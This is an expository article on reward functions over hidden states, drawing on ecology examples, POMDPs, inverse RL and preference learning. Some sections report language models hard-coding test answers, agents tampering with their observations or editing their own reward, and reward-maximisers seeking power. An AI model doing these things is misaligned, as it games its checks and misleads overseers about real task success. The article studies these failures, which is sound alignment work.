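# Reward and Utility Functions over Hidden States

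## What it means for a value to depend on something hidden

A reward function assigns a number to each step of an agent's behaviour. A utility function assigns one to a whole outcome, or to everything that happened from start to finish. Economists, ecologists and computer scientists use these functions to state a goal precisely enough to calculate with. The agent, which may be a person, an agency or a program, should choose the actions with the highest expected total. Most methods for setting the goals of artificial agents compute the reward from something that the agent or an evaluator can see, such as a sensor reading or a person's rating. But people often value things that no one observes directly, and a reward function over hidden states is an attempt to score those things themselves.

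Animal suffering is one hidden state that people care about. A regulator who bans a painful farm procedure wants calves to suffer less, not just to look calmer. Researchers can ask people how they feel, but in other animals felt experience "can be neither reported nor presumed", as Paul and Mendl (2025) write in *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, so researchers rely on signs. They score the faces of mice or sheep on "grimace scales", which they check by comparing animals in painful conditions with controls. They also record distress calls, or test whether an animal treats an ambiguous cue as a sign of something good or bad. Any of these signs can mislead. Even severe lack of food is not a sure sign of misery, because male emperor penguins fast for part of every year and may well not feel chronic hunger while they do.

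Biodiversity is another example. A conservation agency wants a forest to hold many species, but it sees photographs from camera traps, which fire when an animal moves in front of them. The traps miss animals that are small, fast or far away. Their placement also affects the count. *Camera trap placement and the potential for bias due to trails and other features* (Kolowski and Forrester, 2017) reports capture rates up to 9.7 times higher when cameras were aimed at certain small features of the habitat. Re-aiming the cameras can therefore greatly increase the number of photographs without any change in the forest.

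### Unmeasured, out of reach, or disputed

A valued quantity can be hidden for quite different reasons, and more data helps with only some of them.

Often the quantity is perfectly definite and nobody has measured it well. Fish in the sea are the standard case. Memarzadeh and Boettiger (2018), in *Resolving the measurement uncertainty paradox in ecological management*, describe a manager who sets a catch quota each year. The true stock is $x_t$, and the manager sees only an estimate

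$$y_t = \xi_t x_t,$$

where $\xi_t$ is a random error that averages 1. If $c_t$ is the quota, the utility for the year is $\min(c_t, x_t)$, because boats cannot land more fish than there are. Suppose the estimate is 120 tonnes, the sea holds 80, and the manager allows 100. The utility is then 80. The estimate affected the decision but has no place in the formula for what the decision was worth. Planning as if $y_t$ were $x_t$ is tempting and risky: Memarzadeh and Boettiger found that neither a standard optimal policy that assumes perfect measurement nor a quota cut by a fixed fraction for safety was enough to prevent stocks from collapsing when the measurement error was moderate. Still, the remedy is plain enough in principle. A better survey shrinks the error.

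No survey budget would help with the happiness of people one will never meet. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, gives the example of someone who disappeared ten years ago. A friend may hope that the missing person is living a happy life and may never find out. There is a fact of the matter, and the missing person knows it, but nothing the friend will ever observe settles it. The hope is also about the missing person and not about the friend's peace of mind, so a forged letter with good news would not fulfil it. (Wentworth draws a larger conclusion, that human values are functions of variables in people's own models of the world.)

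Biodiversity has a further difficulty, which would remain even if someone counted every animal in the forest. Take two reserves. The first has ten species, of which one makes up 91% of all individuals and the other nine make up 1% each. The second has five species, all equally common. Which is more diverse? By species count the first wins, ten to five. Many ecologists prefer a measure that takes account of how common each species is, and start from the Shannon entropy

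$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of individuals that belong to species $i$. Entropy measures how uncertain one is about the species of an animal picked at random. Its exponential, $\exp(H)$, is the "effective number of species": the number of equally common species that would produce the same entropy. For the first reserve $H$ is about 0.50 and the effective number is about 1.6. For the second it is exactly 5, and the ranking turns round.

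Such conflicts once led some ecologists to call the whole concept of diversity meaningless. Jost (2006), in *Entropy and diversity*, disagrees. In his view people had confused an index of diversity with diversity, rather as if an engineer put the radius of a sphere into a formula that asks for its volume. He converts all the common indices into effective numbers of species by one formula,

$${}^qD = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)},$$

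in which the "order" $q$ fixes how much weight goes to common species. Order 0 is the plain species count. At order 1 the formula itself breaks down, but it approaches $\exp(H)$ as a limit.

| Order $q$ | Ten species, one dominant | Five equal species |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (species count) | 10 | 5 |
| 1 (exponential of Shannon entropy) | 1.6 | 5 |
| 2 (inverse of Simpson concentration) | 1.2 | 5 |

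The conversion usefully puts every index into the same unit, but someone still has to choose the order $q$. The ranking of these two reserves flips at an order of about one third. Jost favours order 1 because it weighs each species exactly by its frequency. A conservationist worried mainly about extinction has a reason to prefer order 0, since the nine scarce species are the most likely to vanish. The two could disagree about the ranking even with the same complete census.

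Suffering is hidden in more than one of these ways. Paul and Mendl define a punisher as anything an animal will work to escape or avoid, and a negative affective state as one that punishers induce. By that definition, an experimenter can measure a negative state in an insect by how hard it works to get away. Paul and Mendl leave open the separate question of whether the insect feels anything. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux advises against using the word "emotion" for animals at all and writes of "survival circuits" instead, while Jaak Panksepp, another neuroscientist, believed that the deep brain systems he studied produce felt emotions in mammals generally. A person who wants fewer punishers and a person who wants less felt pain have different reward functions, even if they accept the same experiments. Measuring feelings may be easier than it looks. Browning and Veit (2023), in *Optimism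 about Measuring Animal Feelings*, call the usual scepticism overblown and argue that thinking about what feelings evolved to do will lead to better measures. If they are right, much of animal suffering is hidden only because no one has measured it yet, but measuring it would not settle whether an unfelt negative state should count.

### States, observations and beliefs

Reasoning about such cases requires a model that separates the world from what the agent sees of it. A *state* is a model's full description of the situation at one time. In a fishery model, the state may be a single number, though the real sea contains much more. A *hidden variable*, also called a latent variable, is a quantity in the model that the agent does not observe and must infer. An *observation* is what the agent or an evaluator receives at one step, and the *history* $h_t$ is the sequence of actions and observations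 so far. A *feature* is a number computed from a state or an observation for use in a reward function, such as the count of species photographed this month.

The usual framework for acting with hidden states is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, write it as a tuple $(S, A, T, R, \Omega, O)$:

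- $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions.
- $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$.
- $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations.
- $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The agent knows all six items but not the current state. It aims to maximise the expected sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The discounted sum assigns a value to a whole sequence of events, so it is a utility function built from single-step rewards.

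In place of the state the agent keeps a *belief* $b$, a probability distribution over the states given the history. After it takes action $a$ and observes $o$, it computes a new belief by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}.$$

The sum is the predicted probability of $s'$ before the observation. The factor in front of it is how likely the observation is if $s'$ is the current state, and the denominator scales the results so that they add up to 1. The agent can discard the history and keep only the belief because, as Kaelbling and colleagues point out, once the agent has computed the belief correctly, further details of past actions and observations would add no information about the current state.

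A conservation example illustrates the formula. In *A primer on partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs)* (2021), Chadès, Pascal and colleagues model a local population of Sumatran tigers as either extinct or extant. Each year the managers can do nothing, manage the threats, or survey with camera traps. If they don't manage the threats, an extant population dies out within the year with probability 0.1. The managers observe only whether a tiger is sighted, and there are no false sightings. If the population is extant, the chance of a sighting is 0.01 in a year without a survey and about 0.78 in a year with one.

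Suppose the managers start out certain that the tigers are there, do nothing for a year, and see none. Their new belief that the population is extant is $0.99 \times 0.9$ divided by $0.99 \times 0.9 + 0.1$, or about 0.90, because the absence of sightings is very weak evidence of extinction. If they had surveyed instead and still seen none, the risk to the tigers would have been the same, but the belief would have fallen to about 0.66, by the same calculation with 0.218 in place of 0.99.

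The reward in this model is about 175 units a year if the tiger population is extant and zero if it is extinct, minus the cost of the managers' actions. It depends on whether there are tigers, not on whether anyone saw one. The managers also do not observe the reward. If they did, they could work out whether the population was extinct.

The belief update works well for a quantity that is merely unmeasured. It also works for one that can't be observed, since a probability can guide action without ever being confirmed, and the friend of the missing person can hold one for life. But the update can't settle a disputed definition. Even if one added a hidden variable for "the right meaning of diversity", no survey result would be more likely under one meaning than under another, so the belief about it would never change. Someone has to decide what the states are, and which of them are good, before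 the calculation starts.

### What a reward can take as its input

Four forms of reward recur in the literature, and they differ in what goes into the brackets.

A *hidden-state reward* $r(s,a)$ takes the state itself. The tiger model has this form. An *observation reward* $r(o,a)$ takes the latest observation, so a manager paid per tiger photograph would be working under one. A reward on the history, $r(h)$, may use everything the agent has done and seen, which lets it treat a photograph taken in an honest survey differently from one taken beside a pile of meat. And a weighted sum of features has the form

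$$r = w_1\varphi_1 + w_2\varphi_2 + \dots + w_n\varphi_n,$$

with a weight $w_i$ for each feature $\varphi_i$. This last form can fall on either side of the line. If the features are true species numbers, the sum is a hidden-state reward, and if they are counts of photographs, it is a reward on observations.

The latest observation and action are part of the history, so any observation reward is also a reward on the history. A hidden-state reward is generally neither. For example, two forests can produce identical histories for years but differ in what lives in them, and any function of the history must give both the same score. An agent can still use the history to compute the expected value of the hidden-state reward, $\sum_s b(s)\,r(s,a)$, which it uses in planning.

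### A reserve with two possible actions

The choice of input can reverse a decision. The following example is an illustration with invented numbers.

A reserve is rich or poor in species, with probability 0.5 each. The manager takes one of two actions, and then a camera survey reports "high" or "low". "Protect" turns a poor reserve into a rich one with probability 0.5 and leaves a rich one rich. The survey then reports "high" with probability 0.9 if the reserve is rich and 0.2 if it is poor. "Bait the cameras" changes nothing in the reserve but makes the report "high" for certain.

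Under protection, the chance that the reserve ends up rich is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. The chance of a high report is then $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.725$.

| Action | Chance of a high report | Chance that the reserve is rich |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | 0.725 | 0.75 |
| Bait the cameras | 1 | 0.5 |

If the manager gets a reward of 1 for a high report, baiting is the better action, with an expected reward of 1 compared with 0.725 for protecting. If the reward of 1 is for a rich reserve, protecting is better, with an expected reward of 0.75 compared with 0.5 for baiting. (Written as $r(s,a)$, with $s$ the state before the action, the second reward is 1 for protecting a rich reserve, 0.5 for protecting a poor one, 1 for baiting a rich one and 0 for baiting a poor one.) The manager has the same knowledge and options in both cases.

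Better cameras would not fix this in this example. Even if the unbaited survey never erred, protecting would produce a high report with probability 0.75, while baiting would still produce one every time. Baiting is *observation tampering*, which means changing what the sensors report instead of the thing they are meant to measure. When tampering guarantees the best possible reading, no action that leaves the sensors alone can earn a higher observation reward.

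Researchers routinely bait camera traps for good reasons, but the same bait becomes tampering when the manager's score is the number of animals on film. In *Baiting/Luring Improves Detection Probability and Species Identification*, Randler, Katzmaier and colleagues (2020) set cameras at 54 sites in a German forest to look for martens, with tuna at 18 sites, scent lures at 18 and no attractant at 18. Over five days, martens appeared at 11 tuna sites, 11 scent sites and 4 sites with no attractant. Tuna yielded about 7 times as many images as no attractant, and scent nearly 19 times as many. The extra images made it easier to tell species apart. The researchers knew where the bait was, and they warned that records from baited cameras may not reflect how abundant a species is compared with others.

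Knowing about the bait makes the same difference in the invented reserve. After protection, the belief that the reserve is rich is $0.675 / 0.725$, or about 0.93, if the report is high, and about 0.27 if it is low. After baiting, the belief stays at 0.5, because baiting guarantees a high report whether or not the reserve is rich. A reward on the history could therefore equal the correct belief at the end. It would average 0.75 for protecting and 0.5 for baiting, the same as the hidden-state reward. This requires a correct account of what the manager did. An evaluator who sees the high report but does not know about the bait would put the chance of a rich reserve at $0.45/0.55$, or about 0.82, and a reward equal to that estimate would again favour baiting.

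A weighted sum of features can also give the right answer. One feature is 1 when the report is high and has weight 1, and another is 1 when there is bait at the cameras and has a negative weight. Any penalty above 0.275 makes protecting the better choice. But the designer has to have thought of bait, which is only one way to raise the count. In Kolowski and Forrester's study, cameras facing fallen logs recorded 17 species, more than any other group of cameras. A manager who moved every camera to a log would incur no penalty.

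## Rewards defined on observations and features

Most people who train artificial agents define rewards on what they can observe. One good reason is that learning by trial and error requires a number after each trial, and a reward on observations provides one immediately. A reward on hidden states often can't. The tiger managers, for example, never observe their reward. A program in their position could use the expected reward instead, but it would first need a good model of tigers and cameras, and people often use trial and error because they lack such a model.

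Observed states and rewards also make it possible to prove that a learning method works. Value iteration, a standard algorithm, estimates the long-run reward from each state and repeatedly updates each estimate using those for the states that can come next. If the set of states is finite and later rewards count for less, the estimates converge to the correct values. An agent can then use them to act optimally, provided it knows which state it is in.

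Perhaps the best reason to define a reward on observations is that the designer doesn't have to translate the goal into the terms of the agent's model. A reward for the number of species has to refer to something in that model, and the designer may not know what the model contains. It might represent the forest as species, patches of colour, or a million unnamed numbers. A reward on the camera's output works with any of these, since both the designer and the agent have access to that output. Even a designer who manages to reward the true number of species will still need a survey to check the result.

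### Reward as part of the input

AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, shows the practice in its purest form. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes an agent that begins with no knowledge of its environment. In each cycle it outputs an action and receives an input, or percept,

$$e_t = (o_t, r_t),$$

which consists of an ordinary observation $o_t$ and a number $r_t$, the reward. The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of these numbers over its lifetime. Hutter gives a simple reason for the separate reward: humans will eventually be the environment that the agent deals with, and they want to dictate what is good and what is wrong.

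To form its expectations, AIXI averages over every environment that a computer program could simulate:

$$\xi = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu.$$

Here $\nu$ is one such environment and $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so each extra bit halves the weight. Environments that predict the percepts badly lose influence as evidence comes in. *From AGI to ASI*, a report of June 2026, still presents AIXI as an upper bound on machine intelligence because no other agent can earn more reward on average across these weighted environments. No computer can run AIXI, so this guarantee applies only to an idealized agent.

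The definition of the percept assumes that reward is observed. Whatever produces $r_t$ is part of the unknown environment. If $r_t$ is a ranger's verdict on the forest, AIXI values a forged verdict as much as an honest one. The advantage is that the theory needs no list of states. The environments in the sum are arbitrary programs, and nobody could go through them all and mark where each one represents the animals.

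Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, let the designer choose a utility function over the whole history of actions and percepts, instead of requiring the goal to be a sum of received rewards. They do this partly because an agent that maximises received reward would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it.

With this wider choice, the designer may also have to decide what a history that breaks off is worth, because some programs in the sum stop producing output after a while. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which a safe action earns 1 per step, while a risky one earns 2 but ends the interaction with probability 0.5. If step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$ and nothing after the end counts, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. A utility defined on the history still assigns the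 same value to two forests that produce the same history.

### Rewards inferred from behaviour

For many tasks, no one can write down a suitable reward. Researchers can instead use inverse reinforcement learning to try to infer one from the behaviour of someone who does the task well. Skalse (2025) points out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that they use this method for two different purposes, to imitate the behaviour or to learn the person's values. Whether the inferred reward matches what the person really wanted hardly matters for imitation, but it matters a great deal for learning values.

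Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set the problem in a Markov decision process, which is a POMDP without the hidden part: the agent observes the state itself. Suppose the reward $R(s)$ depends only on the state. The value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then behaving like the expert is

$$R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V(s'),$$

where $V(s')$ is the expected discounted reward from $s'$ onwards under the expert's behaviour. The first term is the same for every action, so it drops out of the comparison. The expert's behaviour is therefore optimal exactly when, in every state, the expert's action has the highest expected $V(s')$.

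This condition rules out many rewards but always leaves some trivial ones, such as a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell suggest choosing, from the rewards that remain, one under which the expert's behaviour outscores the alternatives by as much as possible. They admit that this is a heuristic.

The condition compares actions state by state, so both the expert and the researcher must know the state. If a manager sets a fishing quota from a noisy survey and the researcher treats the survey estimate as the state, the method can return only a reward on estimates. It then might not distinguish a manager who cares about fish from one who cares about survey figures. Later versions of the method allow hidden states but have identification problems of their own.

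*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* aims lower and gets a useful guarantee. Abbeel and Ng (2004) assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, $w \cdot \varphi(s)$, with unknown weights. The expert's expected total is then

$$w \cdot \mu, \qquad \text{where } \mu = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \varphi(s_t)\Big].$$

The vector $\mu$ contains the expected discounted total of each feature. An imitator that matches $\mu$ gets as much expected reward as the expert whatever the reward weights are, so it doesn't need to find the correct weights. Abbeel and Ng prove that their algorithm gets close to the expert's performance in a small number of rounds, though it may never recover the expert's reward.

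Suppose a ranger's patrols have two recorded features, snares removed and kilometres driven off the track, with expected totals of 12 and 5. The patrols are worth 9.5 if the weights are 1 and −0.5, and 2 if they are 1 and −2. A robot with the same expected totals gets the same score as the ranger with either set of weights. But if the ranger also steers around nests, which are not a recorded feature, the robot can match both totals and still crush every nest on its route. The guarantee covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the chosen features.

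Many weights can fit the same behaviour, and the maximum-entropy version is a way of choosing between them. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a search for the most random behaviour that still matches the expert's feature totals. "Random" here means high causal entropy,

$$H = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t \gamma^t \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

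where $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of the action given the state. The algorithm starts with some weights and computes the behaviour that best combines reward with randomness. It then compares feature totals. If the expert removes more snares than the computed behaviour does, the weight on snares goes up, and the cycle repeats until the totals agree. Because the model expects some randomness, it can treat an expert's odd choices as mistakes instead of having to explain them all. Skalse warns that such models of "noisy optimality" are simple compared with people, whose recorded behaviour differs observably from what the models generate.

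Gleave and Toyer prefer causal entropy to ordinary entropy because it uses only the information the agent has when it acts, which they list as the current state and the earlier states and actions. An agent in a POMDP does not have the current state, so by including it the method assumes that nothing relevant is hidden. Some later systems learn reward functions that take images as input.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

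People can often say which of two attempts is better even when they could not carry out the task themselves. Gleave and Toyer note that researchers can also ask for comparisons about situations missing from an expert's demonstrations, though this requires more mental work from the person who answers.

The usual model is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians first used for rankings. Let $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ be two short segments of an agent's behaviour, such as video clips. Then

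$$\Pr(\sigma^1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{\exp R(\sigma^1)}{\exp R(\sigma^1) + \exp R(\sigma^2)}, \qquad R(\sigma) = \sum_t r(o_t, a_t).$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Developers collect many comparisons and adjust $r$ until the formula makes the recorded answers as probable as possible. Then they train the agent to score well on the fitted $r$.

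For a language model, a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ take the place of the clip, and the formula becomes

$$\Pr(y^1 \text{ preferred} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(r(x,y^2)-r(x,y^1)\big)}.$$

The same method could fit a reward $r(s,a)$ on states instead of observations if the people comparing clips knew the states, but usually they know only what is on the screen. This limitation is easy to overlook with text because the evaluator can read every word of the response. Yet reading a medical answer doesn't fully reveal whether it is true or will help the patient.

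Reward functions also reflect people's beliefs. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what a person wants for its own sake with what the person thinks will lead to it. For example, someone who cares about wildlife may prefer a clip of a robot setting up camera traps because surveys usually help conservation. A reward function fitted to that preference gives the robot credit for setting up cameras, even when more cameras no longer help any animal.

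### Rewards from automatic checks

Scoring is quicker for programs and mathematical answers. A computer runs the response through a set of tests, or compares the final answer with a stored one, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Developers call these "verifiable rewards". They are inexpensive and consistent, and an answer doesn't score higher because it sounds confident. Wyeth and Hutter wrote in December 2025 that developers train leading language models primarily to predict the next piece of text, though reinforcement learning still plays an important role.

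A passed test is an observation that gives evidence about a hidden fact, whether the program is correct. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible inputs, and a developer may test a hundred. A program that stores those hundred answers in a table passes every test and fails on almost all other inputs. If the reward is 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, an honest attempt at a hard problem that succeeds 70% of the time earns 0.7 on average, while the table earns 1.

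Language models do write programs that hard-code test answers. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, uses this as his example of "specification gaming", finding an unintended way to produce a high-scoring output. He reports that leading models often do this, and that Anthropic's 2025 model Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut corners more than any other deployed language model he had used. Hard-coding answers is not observation tampering, because the tests are intact and the program did pass them.

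Secret or randomly generated tests make the table much harder to write, and a formal proof that a program meets its specification closes the gap for that specification. But someone still has to judge whether the specification describes what the users needed. The case for automatic checks is therefore strong when people can state the goal exactly, and weaker the more the goal depends on things outside the program.

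### One observation, many states

A test suite gives the same score to a correct program and a lookup table. Turner's *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* (2019) makes a general argument from this kind of ambiguity. It assumes the designer has a perfect judge, an idealised person who considers each image from the agent's camera at length and rates how good it is, and it uses that rating as the reward. Turner thinks this would still fail, because many states of the world produce the same image and even a perfect judge can't tell them apart from the image alone. A black image might mean that it is night or that something terrible has happened in the dark. A picture of people dying might be real or a skilful fake.

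The behavior such a reward encourages therefore depends on what the agent can do. Turner's example is a reward proportional to the number of blue pixels in the camera image. The agent looks at blue objects in an environment where that is the only way to see blue, but if it can feed its camera a solid blue picture, doing so becomes the best plan. The extreme version is the "delusion box", a device that lets an agent control its own inputs. A comment under the post describes a robot rewarded for seeing blue, with the aim of making it gather blue blocks. The reward works well if the robot can only move blocks, but if it also has a brush and blue paint, it can paint the room.

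Turner suggests that there may be no good reward of this type, which is a stronger claim than that this reward is badly chosen. The invented reserve shows how that can happen if we add a third action, doing nothing, to protecting the reserve and baiting the cameras.

| Action | Chance of a high report | Chance that the reserve is rich |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Protect | 0.725 | 0.75 |
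| Bait the cameras | 1 | 0.5 |

If the reward depends only on the report, protecting is never the single best action, whatever "high" and "low" are worth. Protecting produces high reports more often than doing nothing but less often than baiting, and the expected reward changes steadily with how often the report is high. Baiting is therefore best if "high" is worth more, doing nothing is best if "low" is worth more, and all three actions tie if the values are equal. If the cameras are sealed so that nobody can bait them, a reward of 1 for a high report makes protecting the best action. Sealing the cameras changes the environment's dynamics but not the reward function.

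According to Turner, the problem eases if observations are rich, as when the camera also shows the bait, or if the reward can depend on the action. When the agent observes the whole state of a deterministic environment with finitely many states, the problem disappears in the sense that some reward always makes the desired behaviour the only optimal one, although rewarding blue pixels could still be the wrong choice. Turner adds that scoring the most recent observations together instead of one at a time helps little unless a very large number are included.

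He also exempts learning from human preferences, because people grade whole trajectories. That seems too generous where the score is a sum over steps, as in the Bradley-Terry formula for clips, because the fitted $r(o_t,a_t)$ still scores one step at a time even though people compare whole clips. The advantage is instead that the designer can show people new clips as the agent's behaviour changes, and correct the score when they see paint on the walls. Turner's argument, as he states it, does not apply to a reward on a complete prompt and response, though such a reward can still give a true answer and a convincing false one the same score.

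A different response is to keep the features but stop treating the written reward as the last word. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, imagine an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target, preferably along dirt paths and not over grass. She never thinks of lava. Their robot treats the weights she wrote, $\tilde w$, as evidence about the weights she meant, $w^*$:

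$$\Pr(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,w^* \cdot \varphi \mid \tilde w\,]\big).$$

The expectation is the true value of the robot's behaviour in the training environment when it follows $\tilde w$, and $\beta$ expresses how competent the engineer is. Since there was no lava in training, any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour there. The robot therefore remains uncertain about lava, and a cautious planner goes around it. In simulations, this method did substantially better than taking the written reward literally, including when the engineer had built no lava detector and the robot had only raw sensor readings.

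Such caution is a good remedy for a forgotten feature, as long as the robot can observe that something is new. In the reserve, a high report from baited cameras is identical to any other high report, so a cautious robot that had only the reports would have no reason to be cautious. In a 2026 presentation, de Font Reaulx takes the idea of reward as evidence further, proposing that a latent quantity determines what is valuable and that reward signals are only observations of it.

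### Reward as a tool for shaping behaviour

Turner himself no longer accepts the premise of his 2019 argument. A notice on his website now marks the post "No longer endorsed", because it treats reward functions as descriptions of goals. His alternative appears in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). The essay concerns "policy gradient" methods, which change an agent's behaviour directly, without a model of the world. In the simplest of them, the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$, receives reward $r$, and the training program updates the agent's parameters $\theta$ by

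$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, r\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid h).$$

The gradient is the direction that makes the action more probable in that situation, $\alpha$ is a small fixed step size, and $r$ scales the step. The reward changes the agent from outside, by making some behaviour more likely in future, and the agent need not receive it. AIXI, by contrast, receives the reward as an input and plans to get more of it.

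Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Turner argues that this training strengthens whatever computations led to that action, and those were probably about rubbish and bins. A robot that later learns how the button works has no particular reason to seize it. It may even avoid the button, because pressing it would retrain the robot to stop tidying up. He compares this with evolution, which selected people for reproductive success without making it their main aim.

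If this is right, a reward need not take the valued thing as its input. Even if the trainer rewards what she sees, in a room where appearances are reliable, the robot may come to care about the rubbish itself. A step in the earlier argument would also fail. Staring at a blue screen may be the best possible behaviour under a blue-pixel reward, but an agent that never tried this in training need not end up doing it.

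The scope of this account is disputed. Turner agrees that AIXI maximises reward by construction, and says that he has thought less about agents that plan with a model. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on an online forum, cites the essayist Gwern's opposing view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner has also withdrawn his 2022 argument that agents early in training would have no thoughts about reward for the training to strengthen. He now points out that language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

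Turner therefore considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. He would count an agent as reward-seeking if, across varied tasks, it chose getting more reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time, and also tried to influence the reward signal itself. In support of his prediction, he cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a model towards editing its own reward function, which the model did in well under 1% of trials. The result is encouraging about tampering, but Turner acknowledges that it can't establish the model's motives, since different motives can produce the same behaviour.

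Hidden state also causes a problem for this view, because the same rewards can teach a robot different values. Suppose a trainer rewards a robot for high survey reports in a thousand reserves, all with sealed cameras, and the robot learns to protect wildlife. It may have learned to value rich reserves, high reports, or the routine of patrolling, all of which earned the same reward in training. The trainer finds out which one it learned only when these values favor different actions, for example when someone unseals a camera and leaves a tin of tuna nearby. Turner similarly observes that if the goal is the only red object in a room, rewarding an agent for reaching it also rewards the agent for reaching red things.

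If behavior only looks good during training, the update reinforces it just as it reinforces good behavior. For example, a correct program and a table of stored answers both pass the tests and receive a reward of 1, so training makes both more likely.

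## Rewards defined on the hidden states of a known model

The standard POMDP reward $R(s,a)$ takes the state as an input, so hidden states can be rewarded without extending the framework. But the designer has to supply the states, the dynamics and the observation probabilities. Planning starts from what Kaelbling and colleagues call "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics". Once the designer has defined the states, "tigers are present" is as easy to reward as "a camera photographed a tiger".

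Karl Johan Åström described Markov decision processes with incomplete information in 1965, for problems with a discrete set of states. According to the documentation of a POMDP software package on R-universe, operations researchers then developed the idea and coined the acronym POMDP. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman brought the framework to artificial intelligence in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, where they complained that the existing algorithms were very slow. In a longer paper in 1998, they presented a faster exact algorithm, used the example of a robot that loses track of its location in office corridors, and explained what an agent should do about a reward that it can't compute.

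### Replacing the state with a belief

An agent that doesn't know $s$ can't evaluate $r(s,a)$, but it can average over the states it considers possible:

$$\rho(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,r(s,a).$$

The *belief reward* is the average reward over the hidden states, weighted by the probability the agent's belief assigns to each. Kaelbling and colleagues admit it looks strange, since the agent seems to earn reward merely for believing it is in a good state. They answer that a belief computed from a correct model gives the true probabilities of the states, so the average is the true expected reward.

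The argument takes two steps. Let a policy be any rule that picks the action $a_t$ from the history $h_t$, perhaps with some randomness unrelated to the state. Given the history and the action, the state is $s$ with probability $b_t(s)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r(s_t,a_t)\mid h_t,a_t\,] = \sum_s b_t(s)\,r(s,a_t) = \rho(b_t,a_t).$$

The law of total expectation says that an overall average equals the average of the averages within each case. Here the cases are the possible histories and actions. Taking that average, multiplying by $\gamma^t$ and adding up the steps gives

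$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \rho(b_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Since this holds for every policy, a policy that maximises one side also maximises the other. The two totals can still differ in any particular run. After a year without a survey or a sighting, the tiger managers believe with probability 0.90 that the population is extant. Their belief reward for doing nothing in the next year is about 157 units, while the actual reward is 175 or zero. (The equality is about expected reward and doesn't carry over to regret, the reward lost in comparison with an agent that knew the true environment from the start.)

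The equality also requires a correct model. In the invented reserve, a manager whose model left out the bait would earn belief reward for a mistaken belief.

### Two doors and a tiger

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate planning under a belief with a small puzzle. An agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a prize. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a reward of -100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of -1 and correctly identifies the tiger's door with probability 0.85. After the agent opens a door, the puzzle starts again with the tiger placed at random.

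With no information, opening either door is worth $(10-100)/2 = -45$. Suppose the agent hears the tiger on the left. It now believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is there, and opening the right-hand door is worth

$$0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5.$$

If it listens again and hears a sound from the left again, the probability rises to $0.85^2/(0.85^2+0.15^2)$, or about 0.970, and opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of about $+6.7$. Sounds from opposite sides cancel exactly, so the probability depends only on how many more sounds have come from one side than the other.

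| Lead of one side | Probability that the tiger is there | Expected reward for opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 |

The best long-run policy is to listen until one side leads by two, and then open the other door. Reaching that lead takes about 2.7 listens on average, so each round earns about 4.0. With only one round and no discounting, it would be better to wait for a lead of three, which earns about 5.2. When there is a new prize after every round, the extra listening isn't worth the delay. If the agent's hearing is right only 65% of the time, Kaelbling and colleagues find that it should wait for a lead of five.

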